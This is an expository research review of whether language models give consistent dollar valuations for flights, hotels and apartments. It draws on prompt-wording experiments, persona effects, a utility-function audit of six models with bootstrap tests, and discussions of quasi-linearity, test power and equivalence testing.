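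Mohammadi also divided the credit for a single answer among the 49 words, values and line breaks in the prompt. For Muse Glimmer's main answer, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit, and the most influential piece was the letter B in the instruction to answer "A or B". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four pieces out of 49 would get 8.2% if all counted equally, and the method compares the real prompt with a row of underscores, where a price on its own means very little. The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen, treating everything except the four values as one piece raised the values' median share from 19.1% to 64.7%. The direct comparisons between intact questions are easier to interpret.

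### One added word, and one added sentence

Sellers write "only $200" to make a price seem low. Mohammadi counts this as an intervention because it is meant to change the answer. With the original wording, it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531.

Mohammadi then tested "only" in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. The word raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. It had no effect when the sole edit was replacing "costs" with "is priced at". A researcher who tested a single wording could therefore have reported a framing effect, no effect or the opposite effect, depending on the wording chosen.

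In the two Gemma models, by contrast, the word "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings for the larger model and 994 for the smaller. This is the opposite of what a seller would want, but the effect is so consistent that testing almost any single wording would have given the right conclusion about these models. Testing many wordings is necessary when a model's response to a word is unstable, not when it is merely unexpected.

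A persona is also an intervention, even a very short one. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, though the sentence gives no information about the person's tastes or budget. It does change who is answering, because without it the question is about the preference of an AI system, which has no use for a flight. The change in the answer is therefore not clearly a mistake, but its size would have been hard to predict.

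A more informative persona had a more predictable effect. When Mohammadi's prompt described a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying, the probability that the model would choose the cheaper flight rose to almost exactly one.

### From choices to dollars per hour

Mohammadi used the choices to estimate willingness to pay (WTP) for an hour saved, although none of the prompts included a request for a dollar figure. For each wording, the study fits a linear formula to the log-odds on all 16 flight questions, using the differences in price and travel time. The WTP is the coefficient for an hour divided by the coefficient for a dollar. The table shows the rounded results in dollars per hour.

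| | Qwen 3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 55 | 61 | 51 | 51 |
| Range over 1,024 wordings | 50–65 | 47–86 | 44–57 | 45–60 |
| "You are a consumer" | 53 | 57 | 59 | 52 |
| Budget-conscious consumer | 31 | 46 | 25 | 25 |

For three of the models, describing a budget-conscious consumer lowers the WTP well below anything that rewording alone produces. For Muse Glimmer, the same description gives a WTP of $46, only just outside the range produced by rewording the question without a persona.

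The ranges are wide enough to affect a purchase. An agent using Gemma 4 12B's estimates would value the three hours saved by Flight B at $136 to $179, depending on the wording. Flight B costs $150 more, so the agent would book it under some wordings and not under others.

Gemma 4 12B also shows that a single choice can be misleading. "You are a consumer" changed its strong preference for the cheaper flight to near indifference, but its WTP rose only from $51 to $52. The WTP estimate uses all 16 questions, only two of which require a trade-off between money and time. In the other 14, one flight is clearly better or the two are identical.

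That makes the dollar estimates look steadier, and it also limits what they mean. Every question uses the same two prices, $150 apart, and the same two travel times, three hours apart. With this design the formula reduces to

WTP per hour = $50 × (average effect of three hours) / (average effect of $150),

where both effects are in log-odds. Nothing forces the two effects to be equal. But a model that gave one point to the cheaper flight and one to the faster flight, and ignored the amounts, would come out at exactly $50 an hour. All four models came out between $51 and $61 under the original wording. To find out whether they were really weighing dollars against hours, researchers would have to repeat the test with other price and time gaps and see whether the figure stayed the same.

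Some results for other products were less stable. For hotels, Muse Glimmer's WTP for being a mile closer to the city centre was $12 with the original wording and ranged from $11 to $29 across 2,048 wordings. For smartphones, its choices depended too weakly on price in 185 of the 2,048 wordings for Mohammadi to calculate a WTP.

### Rewording the hotel rooms

Reusens and colleagues ran similar checks on their hotel dilemmas, where the models choose for a user. They wrote three paraphrases of the room descriptions and gave the models no information about the user. Gemini-3.1-Pro's willingness-to-pay estimates varied fairly little across the paraphrases. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama 3.3 70B's varied most, with some estimates for the view, club access and the smartphone falling below zero.

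The paraphrases changed more than presentation. One describes the club's benefits as "exclusive amenities", and another calls them "perks" that the guest can "enjoy". This warmer language may explain some of the change in Llama's answers, and it makes the stability of Gemini's answers more impressive.

They also swapped the two rooms in every dilemma, so that room A became room B, without changing anything else about either room. The table gives two of the resulting willingness-to-pay estimates in Hong Kong dollars.

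| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club access, original order | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Club access, swapped order | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 |
| Harbour view, original order | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Harbour view, swapped order | 193 | 365 | 241 |

Part of this variation is estimation error. Each figure comes from 240 choices, and in the original order GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Reusens and colleagues paired the rooms into a new set of dilemmas without rewording anything, some estimates also changed, especially Llama's for the view and the floor. To test a paraphrase fairly, researchers would need to check whether it changes WTP by more than a new set of dilemmas does.

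Llama's estimates may also exaggerate the changes in its choices, because its price coefficient was the closest to zero of the three.

Changing the length of the descriptions had the largest effects. The original prompt describes the club's breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues removed this detail and stated only whether the user had club access, Llama's willingness to pay (WTP) for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both room orders, WTP for the club roughly halved in all three models. A longer description of the harbour, which mentioned boats and sunsets, nearly doubled Gemini's WTP for the view and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

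Reusens and colleagues treat this as a weakness that hotels could exploit by describing a feature at greater length. That is a real concern for the view, where much of the added text is praise. The club result is harder to interpret, because the shorter version also leaves out the breakfast and the cocktails. A guest who doesn't know about these benefits has good reason to pay less, and they could plausibly make up half of the club's value. A better test of length would mention every benefit in both versions and vary only the number of words.

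Two other checks changed the estimates less. Showing the prices in US dollars left most estimates similar, although GPT-4o's WTP for the club became more extreme. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 and running the dilemmas ten times gave estimates close to the originals, with Llama's again the most spread out. Testing temperature alone would not have shown Reusens and colleagues the effect of the longer descriptions.

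### Paraphrase compared with a change of context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of paraphrasing a question with that of a larger change, altering the task around it. They studied models' own preferences, not judgments for a user. In one experiment, models compared pairs drawn from 15 countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and having "better vibes". Some prompts contained only the question. Others made it part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

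For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing made a statistically significant difference to the choices in 3 of 30 comparisons. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 at the usual 5% threshold, so the paraphrases had little detectable effect. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150.

This is the same model whose WTP estimates varied most when Reusens and colleagues paraphrased their hotel-room prompts. The two findings are compatible, because a paraphrase that changes a few close decisions can leave a ranking of countries almost unchanged but greatly change a ratio such as WTP. Trhlik and colleagues also counted only the decisions that stayed the same when the two options swapped places, about 80% of the total. This removes many of the close decisions, which Mohammadi's edits could reverse. But they applied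 the same rule when they changed the context, so it doesn't explain why context mattered so much more than wording.

Trhlik and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the problem of dollar values. They had five models compare 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved and animals saved, and fitted a utility scale to the choices in each context. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That variation could be acceptable in software that only ranks options, but not in software that stores a dollar amount.

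A change of context may also carry information. A news article and a Reddit post have different readers, so a model might reasonably write different things for them. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in what it inferred the user expected. However, most differences in context should be irrelevant to a traveller's WTP. The most she would pay for a flight is the same whether the assistant is filling in a booking form or drafting an email to her.

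In the second experiment, the bare question gave some of the most unusual rankings, and the largest differences were between it and the Reddit post, so it was not a neutral baseline either. Developers often test a template on its own before building it into a longer conversation, and the dollar amounts may change at that point even if the template's wording stays the same.

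## Can one utility function reproduce the answers given under one utterance?

In each test, Ford and colleagues kept the utterance fixed and used one template for all item queries and another for all offer-pair queries. No prompt contained an earlier question or answer. Only the items, the prices and the kind of question varied, so any contradictions between answers can't be due to paraphrasing or earlier turns in the conversation.

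### What Ford and colleagues asked

Ford and colleagues collected the replies on 27 and 28 July 2026 from six models: GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B. The first two are from OpenAI.

The 19 flights differ in travel time and airline, and the 21 apartments differ in floor area, commute, bedrooms and building type. The three hotel rooms differ only in rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars), and each appears at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, which makes nine offers. Ford and colleagues wrote three utterances for each domain. One makes a low price the main priority, and the other two give more weight to travel time, space or quality.

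An audit group consists of one model, one domain and one utterance, with their items and queries. Each model has nine groups.

For each utterance, Ford and colleagues chose six pairs of flights or apartments, or four pairs of hotel offers. They asked about each pair directly and by two indirect routes, each through an intermediate offer. For example, one route from a five-hour Delta flight to an eight-hour American one could change the airline first, and the other the travel time. Each pair therefore took five offer-pair queries, one direct and two for each route, or 240 across all nine utterances. The 60 item queries brought the total to 300. Each query was run 15 times, so each model gave 4,500 answers.

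The researchers settled the wording in pilot runs. After revising the original prompt by hand, they compared five small variants of the offer-pair template and kept one that puts the output, a signed number, first. They wanted the meaning of a plus or minus sign to be clear, the replies to be readable by software, and the answers to stay within a plausible range. They did not select the wording for its consistency. Selecting for high or low consistency would have made the models look more or less consistent than they are. But rejecting wordings that gave absurd answers may also have removed some glaring contradictions.

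Ford and colleagues also used the pilots to set the maximum reply length. Only 67.8% of GPT-OSS's replies contained a usable number when the limit was 400 tokens (words or parts of words), but all of them did when it was 2,000. They fixed these settings before analysing the main runs, but did not register their plan with an outside body. They have released the 300 prompts, the script that runs them and the pilot results, so other researchers can repeat the audit with a different model or template.

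### Finding the best single utility function

The hypothesis is that, for each group, some utility function U gives the model's long-run average answer to every query. As before, the predicted answer is U(x) for an item query and [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p] for an offer-pair query.

To test this, Ford and colleagues look for the values of U, one per item, that come closest to the observed averages. The method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. The lack of fit is the typical size of the errors that remain:

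T = √[(1/Q) × Σ(average answer − fitted answer)²],

where Q is the number of queries in the group and the sum runs over all of them. Every query counts equally.

In the earlier example, flight X costs $200, flight Y costs $300, and the item queries return $260 and $340. These values imply an offer-pair answer of −$20. If the model answers −$60 instead, the best fit values X at $273.33 and Y at $326.67, which implies an offer-pair answer of −$46.67. Each of the three answers then differs from the fit by $13.33, so T is $13.33.

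The disagreement between the two kinds of question is $40, which is three times T because the fit spreads it over three answers. T can therefore be small even when particular answers disagree by more.

### Separating inconsistency from chance

Even a perfectly consistent model would have a T above zero, because averages of 15 replies contain some random error. If the replies to every query have the same standard deviation σ, the expected square of T is

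E[T²] = [(Q − K)/Q] × σ²/n + (1/Q) × Σδ²,

where K is the number of values that the fit can choose freely, n is the number of replies per query, and each δ is the part of a query's error that would remain however often the researchers repeated it. More calls shrink the first term but not the second.

A flight group has 38 queries and 19 free values. If replies to a query have a standard deviation of $20, chance alone would produce a T of about $3.70 with 15 replies per query and about $0.37 with 1,500.

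The real replies don't all vary by the same amount, so Ford and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that estimates the effect of chance by resampling the data. They calculate how far each reply lies from the average for its query. If three replies to an item query are $250, $260 and $270, the deviations are −$10, $0 and +$10. They then draw deviations at random, with replacement, and add each one to the fitted utility function's answer to that query. In the example, the fitted value of X is $273.33, so each simulated reply would be $263.33, $273.33 or $283.33.

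Doing this for every query produces an artificial set of replies that varies as much as the real one but comes from a single utility function. Ford and colleagues fit a new utility function to the artificial replies and calculate T again. They need a new fit each time because the original fit also matched some of the random error.

They repeat the procedure 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated T values that are at least as large as the real one, after adding one to both the count and the total so that the p-value can never be zero.

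Each model has nine groups, so testing each group at the usual cutoff of 0.05 could produce at least one false rejection up to 45% of the time. Ford and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by nine to give a cutoff of 0.0056. A group fails only if at most ten of its 2,000 simulated values match or exceed the real T.

Five of the six models failed in all nine groups. Qwen failed in four, although it had the largest average lack of fit for flights and hotels. For most of the failing groups, at most one of the 2,000 simulations produced a T as large as the real one.

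### How large is the lack of fit?

With enough calls, the test could detect an inconsistency of a few cents, so the size of the lack of fit matters as well as the p-value. The table gives the average T over the three utterances in each domain. Percentages are of the average listed price of the offers that Ford and colleagues set out to compare, excluding the intermediate stops.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
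|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $16.90 (4.6%) | $38.30 (1.6%) | $109.20 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $7.70 (2.1%) | $47.50 (2.0%) | $104.00 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $14.60 (4.0%) | $51.70 (2.2%) | $105.70 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $10.90 (3.0%) | $73.90 (3.2%) | $127.60 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18.10 (4.9%) | $142.30 (6.1%) | $198.00 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18.40 (5.0%) | $65.30 (2.8%) | $247.20 (44.9%) |

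The percentages for flights and apartments are relative to the price of the whole item, so a small percentage can still be a lot of money. Llama's 6.1% for apartments is $142 a month, or about $1,700 a year. A renter choosing between two apartments at similar rents could easily care about a smaller difference than that.

The hotel percentages are higher partly because the fit is less flexible, not only because of how models value hotel rooms. Each flight group has 19 free values for 38 queries and each apartment group has 21 for 39, but each hotel group has only three for 23, so the fit can absorb less of the disagreement. If the errors were purely random, those left after the fit would be about 70% of their original size in flights and apartments and 93% in hotels. That would make the hotel percentages about a third larger than the others, but they are between 4 and 16 times as large.

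The prices are probably more important. Each hotel room appears at three prices, the highest ten times the lowest, and the fit must give the room the same value at all three. The 19 flights appear in only 21 offers, and the 21 apartments in 21, so almost every flight or apartment has a single price. If the listed price affects the value a model assigns to an item, the hotel queries are much more likely to reveal it.

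### Direct answers, indirect routes and single items

T shows that the answers disagree but not where. Ford and colleagues use two narrower checks, called P1 and P2, to find out.

P1 compares the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along an indirect route. Suppose a third flight, M, costs $240 and is worth $290 to the user, which leaves her $50 better off. Flight X leaves her $60 better off and flight Y $40. The model should answer −$10 for the step from X to M and −$10 for the step from M to Y. These add up to −$20, the correct direct answer for X to Y. M's value doesn't affect the sum, because it is added in the first step and subtracted in the second. If the model answered +$5 and −$10 for the steps and −$20 for the direct question, the P1 disagreement would be $15.

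P2 compares the direct answer with the two item-query answers. In the example, the item-query answers imply −$20 and the direct answer is −$60. The disagreement is $40, or 16% of the mean listed price of $250.

Each check combines three averages, each with its own random error. If the standard error of each average is $5, the standard error of the disagreement is about $9, and its 95% confidence interval extends about $17 either way. A disagreement of $40 would then be clearly different from zero, but one of $15 would not.

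Ford and colleagues count a comparison as a failure if the interval excludes zero. They also count supported reversals, in which the two methods favour different offers and each method's interval excludes zero. In the example, −$60 and −$20 both favour flight X, so there is no reversal. The +$10 answer in the earlier example would switch the choice to Y, although it is only $30 from −$20.

| Model | P1 failures (of 96) | P2 failures (of 48) | P2 supported reversals (of 48) |
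|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (68.8%) | 41 (85.4%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 (53.1%) | 37 (77.1%) | 4 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (38.5%) | 40 (83.3%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 (39.6%) | 31 (64.6%) | 2 (4.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (55.2%) | 42 (87.5%) | 5 (10.4%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 (6.2%) | 20 (41.7%) | 1 (2.1%) |

P2 fails more often than P1 for every model, and its disagreements are generally larger relative to price. Both checks use the same direct answers, so if odd direct answers were the only problem, P1 should fail about as often as P2, unless the answers in one check were noisier. P2's higher failure rate suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from switching between the two kinds of question. The failures aren't independent, though, because a single odd direct answer can cause two P1 failures and one P2 failure.

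Large lack of fit was most common in hotel comparisons, but reversals occurred least often there. Across the six models, P2 reversed the preferred offer in 12 of 108 flight comparisons, 6 of 108 apartment comparisons and 1 of 72 hotel comparisons. The lower end of the confidence interval for the disagreement was at least 25% of the mean price in 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons, but in only 6 flight comparisons and 3 apartment comparisons.

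This is probably because hotel prices in the audit can differ by $450 or $900, so one offer is often much better than the other and an error of $100 doesn't change the choice. Two flight offers can be close enough that $20 decides between them. The flight answers may therefore cause more trouble for software that only has to pick an offer, but the hotel answers are clearly worse for software that stores a dollar value and uses it to limit spending.

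Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other when language models grade other models' responses. *TrustJudge* finds that a response with a lower score can beat a higher-scoring one when the model compares them directly. It attributes part of the problem to coarse rating scales, which discard information. Dollar answers could lose information in a similar way if the model rounds them. For example, rounding $260 and $340 to the nearest $50 would give $250 and $350, increasing the difference between the flights from $80 to $100.

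### Why small steps may not add up

P1 matters for software that builds a large comparison out of small ones. Such software might ask a model about a slightly longer flight, then one slightly longer again, because easy questions seem safer. Ford and colleagues tested this with four paths, two that changed an apartment's floor area and two that changed a flight's travel time, and divided each path into 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

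The average disagreement was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2 for every model. For GPT-OSS, it rose from 8.3% of the mean price with 2 steps to 36.2% with 16. For Llama, it rose from 0.5% to 10.5%, although it was slightly higher with 8 steps than with 16. With only four paths and one utterance for each, these results can't establish how the disagreement grows in general.

Rounding could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model says that cutting a flight from eight hours to five is worth $90. If the cut is split into sixteen equal steps, each saves about 11 minutes and should be worth about $5.60. If the model rounds each step to $10, the steps add up to $160. If it treats 11 minutes as too little to matter, they add up to $0. The example shows how individually sensible answers can add up to a bad total, but Ford and colleagues did not test whether rounding was the cause.

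### Which utterances had the largest lack of fit?

Ford and colleagues report T for every utterance but don't test whether the differences between utterances are larger than chance would produce, so the pattern in their figures is only suggestive. The table gives T in dollars for flights and apartments. The "balanced" utterances ask for a compromise between a low price and other features.

| Model | Flights: price | Flights: time | Flights: balanced | Apartments: rent | Apartments: space | Apartments: balanced |
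|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7 | 26.5 | 13.5 | 28.2 | 52.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 13.0 | 35.0 | 78.4 | 41.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.5 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 40.3 | 111.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 17.1 | 18.8 | 139.8 | 116.6 | 170.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21.1 | 15.1 | 19.1 | 67.3 | 75.4 | 53.1 |

The time-focused utterance has the largest T in four of the six models, and the space-focused utterance has the largest T in five. In hotels, the price-focused utterance has the smallest T in five models. Within a row, the model, the items and the queries for a given domain are the same under every utterance, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

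One possible explanation is that the models are working with larger dollar values. A user who puts a short trip first should value an hour saved more than one who puts a low fare first, so the differences in value between flights should be larger in dollars. If a model's answers are wrong by the same proportion in both cases, its dollar errors will be larger too. GPT-5.5's T is about 2.8 times as large under the time-focused utterance as under the price-focused one. If it values an hour at $42 under the time-focused utterance and $15 under the price-focused one, it is equally inconsistent in relative terms. Ford and colleagues report percentages of listed prices, which are the same for every utterance, so these percentages don't correct for the difference in scale.

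The wording of the utterances could also contribute. Both the time-focused and the balanced flight utterances use the vague phrase "somewhat more", but the balanced one has a smaller T in the four models that follow the pattern, so the phrase alone can't explain the pattern. The space-focused apartment utterance adds a condition, "while still staying within a reasonable rental budget". A model that takes this literally might value extra space highly up to some rent and very little above it. That would be a sensible reading, but the audit's utility function doesn't include a budget.

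To separate these explanations, researchers could divide T by the spread of the fitted values to see whether the errors had grown faster than the values. They could also resample the replies under two utterances and check whether the difference in T was larger than chance would produce. One utterance isn't enough for a developer's consistency check, because Claude's T for flights was 2.9% of the price under one utterance and 7.2% under another.

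### Is quasi-linearity the problem?

When the test rejects, at least one of three assumptions is wrong: that the model has stable values for the items, that it treats every dollar alike, as quasi-linear utility requires, or that it understands the questions in the same way as the software interprets the answers. The test can't show which of these has failed.

A consistent person could fail the audit because of the second assumption. Suppose a traveller thinks about prices in percentages, so that a rise from $200 to $220 bothers her as much as one from $300 to $330. Her satisfaction with an offer is then v(x) − k ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how much she minds a given percentage increase. Let her be willing to pay at most $260 for flight X and $340 for flight Y. To match X at $200, Y would have to cost

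$200 × 340/260 = $261.54.

Y's listed price is $300, so her answer to the offer-pair query is −$38.46. The audit's expected answer is −$20, so it would record a disagreement of about $18 even though she has not contradicted herself.

The effect can be much larger when prices vary as widely as they do in the hotel queries. Suppose she would pay at most $150 for the 2.8-star room and $300 for the five-star room, so the better room is always worth twice the price to her. She first compares the 2.8-star room at $100 with the five-star room at $550, then the same rooms at $550 and $1,000. The price gap is $450 both times, so quasi-linear utility requires the same answer, −$300. She would answer −$350 the first time, because she would pay $200 for the better room. The second time she would pay $1,100 for it, so she would answer +$100 and choose the five-star room instead.

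Some models do respond to prices in this way. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels at prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Of the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, ten were better described by a linear response, in which every dollar counts equally, ten by a logarithmic one, in which equal percentage changes count equally, and one equally well by both. Two small models hardly reacted to price until it reached about $200. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms slightly above the cheapest tenth of prices, which suggests that it treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality. The models chose without a user's utterance, so they may respond differently when a user describes her priorities. But the results make it risky to assume that every dollar counts equally.

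Quasi-linearity is also a questionable assumption about people. *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2019) examined two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households and found that no household's purchases fitted a quasi-linear utility function exactly. The smallest dollar loss that had to be allowed in every four-week period to make the purchases fit averaged $31.96, against average spending of $213.75. In a laboratory experiment reported in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021), people chose between contracts that offered different payments for different amounts of data entry. The choices of 77% of the subjects were consistent with some utility function, and 86% of those subjects were also consistent with a quasi-linear one.

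The two results may differ because a household's needs and income can change over two years, whereas an experiment is short. A shopping agent deals with one purchase at a time, which is closer to the experiment. Still, an agent that perfectly imitated one of the households in the grocery study would fail a sufficiently precise test of quasi-linearity. A tiny violation may not matter, so it is useful to report the lack of fit in dollars, as both Ford and colleagues and Allen and Rehbeck do. Their measures aren't comparable, though, because the grocery figure is a loss that no period may exceed, while T is a typical error.

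When Allen and Rehbeck averaged purchases across all the households, the averages fit a quasi-linear utility function because individual departures cancelled out. Ford and colleagues also average, over 15 replies to each query, but the disagreements remain. The replies therefore depart from a quasi-linear pattern in the same direction often enough that averaging doesn't cancel the departures out.

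Apartments had the smallest percentage lack of fit in four of the six models, which is weak evidence against wealth effects as the main cause. If wealth effects were the main cause, apartments should probably fit worst, because an extra $1,000 a month in rent changes what a person can afford far more than an extra $100 on a flight. The evidence is weak because the domains are designed so differently, and it doesn't rule out the percentage thinking in the example.

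Other evidence that answers to two kinds of question contradict each other doesn't depend on quasi-linearity. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, describes models whose choices between gambles conflict with the prices they set. Suppose a model would need at least $30 to give up the safer gamble and at least $40 to give up the riskier one. Since $40 is better than $30, it should prefer the riskier gamble, whether or not each extra dollar is worth the same. If it chooses the safer one, its answers conflict. The post suggests that choosing may draw attention to the probability of winning, while pricing may draw attention to the size of the prize. An offer-pair query might likewise draw attention to the gap between two prices, which an item query doesn't show.

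The third assumption, that the software reads the answers correctly, may also be wrong. The item template doesn't state the alternative, but this wouldn't raise T or the P2 disagreement if the model assumed the same alternative every time. A sign error would matter more. If a model's valuation was −$20 but it wrote +$20, the answers would disagree by $40 even if its valuations of the flights were consistent. Ford and colleagues chose their wording to avoid this, but they used only one wording for each kind of question in the main audit. They also didn't compare the dollar answers with choices between offers, so the audit doesn't show whether Reusens and colleagues' method would have given more consistent values.

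The objection matters more for some conclusions than for others. Software that subtracts a listed price from a stored value relies on quasi-linearity, so it can go wrong whichever assumption has failed. But the claim that the models contradict themselves is stronger, and supporting it requires a test that doesn't assume every dollar has the same value.

Such a test would require only a small change to the audit. If the model's answers imply that the user would pay at most $260 for flight X and $340 for flight Y, researchers could offer the flights at those prices and repeat the offer-pair query. Each flight would then be as good for her as buying nothing, so the answer should be zero. This holds for the traveller who thinks in percentages as well as for one with quasi-linear utility, provided that both item queries assume the same alternative and no hard budget limit applies. If the average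 answer were −$40, the curved response to price in the earlier examples could not explain it.

The same idea works for indirect comparisons. Researchers would first ask what price makes flight M as good as X at $200, then offer M at that price and ask what price makes Y as good as M. Since all three offers would be equally good, the final price of Y should match the one from the direct question. If the P1 and P2 disagreements largely disappeared in these versions, quasi-linearity would probably be the cause, and developers could try a utility function with a different response to price. If the disagreements remained, changing the response to price would not be enough to fix them.

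## If the test does not reject, have the answers been shown to be consistent?

The test did not reject Qwen 3.6 27B in five of its nine audit groups (all three for apartments and two of the three for flights). This doesn't show that one utility function describes Qwen's answers in those groups, because a group can also pass when the replies to each query vary so much that an average of 15 can't reveal a disagreement.

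### Why the larger lack of fit passed

The table compares Qwen with Claude Opus 4.8 on the apartment queries under the rent-focused utterance. Both models answered the same queries the same number of times.

| | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of fit, T | $67.3 | $28.2 |
| p-value | 0.379 | Below 0.001 |
| Result at the 0.0056 cutoff | Not rejected | Rejected |

Qwen's answers were further from any single utility function, yet only Claude's failed. The earlier formula for the expected square of T shows how this can happen. With Q = 39 queries, K = 21 free values and n = 15 replies per query, it becomes

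E[T²] = (18/39) × σ²/15 + (1/39) × Σδ²,

where σ is again the standard deviation of the replies to a query and each δ is a persistent error.

Suppose Qwen is perfectly consistent, so that every δ is zero. The formula then gives a T of about $67 if σ is $384. Chance alone can therefore account for all of Qwen's lack of fit if replies to the same query typically land $384 a month from their average. The p-value fits this explanation, because chance produced a T at least as large as the real one in about 38% of the simulations, as it would if σ were roughly $370.

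If σ were $161 for Claude, chance could explain a T of $28.2, and the p-value would not be below 0.001. For the p-value to be that low, σ has to be below about $105. Qwen's replies therefore seem to have varied more than three times as much as Claude's.

Ford and colleagues don't report how much the replies vary, so these figures are inferred from T and the p-values. The inference also assumes that the replies to every query vary equally, which the audit's bootstrap doesn't require. Replies about a $3,400 apartment may well vary more than replies about a $1,400 one.

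Some of Qwen's noise may come from its settings. After pilots with reasoning on, Ford and colleagues ran Qwen with reasoning off, whereas Claude could reason before answering. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that models' ratings were always more spread out when the models didn't write a brief explanation first. For GPT-4o's ratings of single responses on one benchmark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Qwen might therefore have been less noisy with reasoning on, but this isn't certain. They measured the second figure after a single explanation, so it leaves out any variation between explanations, which repeated calls to a reasoning model would include. They also studied older models, and ratings rather than dollar amounts.

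The noise is a problem in itself for software that asks each question only once. A single reply from Qwen could easily be $370 a month away from its average, more than most of the inconsistencies the audit was designed to find.

### How much inconsistency could the test have missed?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real problem of a given size. Jak, Jorgensen and colleagues (2020), in *Analytical power calculations for structural equation modeling*, explain how to calculate it for tests of whether a statistical model fits its data. Their method carries over to the audit if we divide the squared errors by the noise in each average:

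X = 39T² / (σ²/15).

For a consistent model, X averages 18, the number of queries minus the number of free values. Persistent errors raise that average by Σδ² / (σ²/15). The test's power is the probability that X exceeds the cutoff of about 36.8.

The persistent lack of fit is the value that T would approach with unlimited replies. If Qwen's persistent lack of fit were $28, as large as Claude's whole T, and σ were $384, the test would have rejected only about one time in 40. The persistent lack of fit would have to be about $86 for the test to reject four times out of five. To detect $28 that reliably, Ford and colleagues would have needed about 140 replies to each query instead of 15.

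The correction for testing nine groups also makes it easier to pass. Qwen's five passing groups had p-values of 0.379, 0.171, 0.058, 0.025 and 0.010, so two would have failed at the usual cutoff of 0.05. The lower cutoff is reasonable when the aim is to avoid wrongly rejecting a consistent model. It is less suitable when a developer wants to rely on a pass, because more inconsistent groups will pass.

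Taken together, the five passes are evidence of inconsistency. Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values into one, gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the hypothesis that all five groups are consistent. The P2 comparisons, which check direct answers against item-query answers, also weakly suggest inconsistency. In Qwen's apartment groups, 4 of 18 comparisons had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, where chance would produce about one. Some of these comparisons share answers, so this is weaker evidence than four independent failures.

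### Testing for agreement instead of disagreement

To support a claim of consistency, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they start from the hypothesis that the disagreement is large enough to matter and see whether the data can reject it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first choose a range of differences small enough to ignore, then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. They use a 90% interval because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5% each, one for each end of the range.

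Suppose a developer decides in advance to ignore P2 disagreements of up to $15 in either direction, and uses an equivalence test to check whether the disagreement is within that range. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that combining an equivalence test with the ordinary test gives four possible outcomes.

| Average disagreement | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
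|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $9 | $22 to $58 | $25 to $55 | Inconsistent, and not shown to be small |
| $5 | $1 | $3 to $7 | $3 to $7 | Inconsistent, but by too little to matter |
| $2 | $3 | −$4 to $8 | −$3 to $7 | Consistent to within $15 |
| $5 | $9 | −$13 to $23 | −$10 to $20 | Undetermined |

An ordinary test does not reject in either of the last two rows, although only one of them supports a claim of consistency.

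T can't be negative, so an equivalence test for a whole audit group needs only an upper limit. Jak and colleagues describe a similar test, of "not-close fit", for structural equation models, which represent assumed relationships among many variables. A model passes only if the upper confidence limit on its error is below a threshold.

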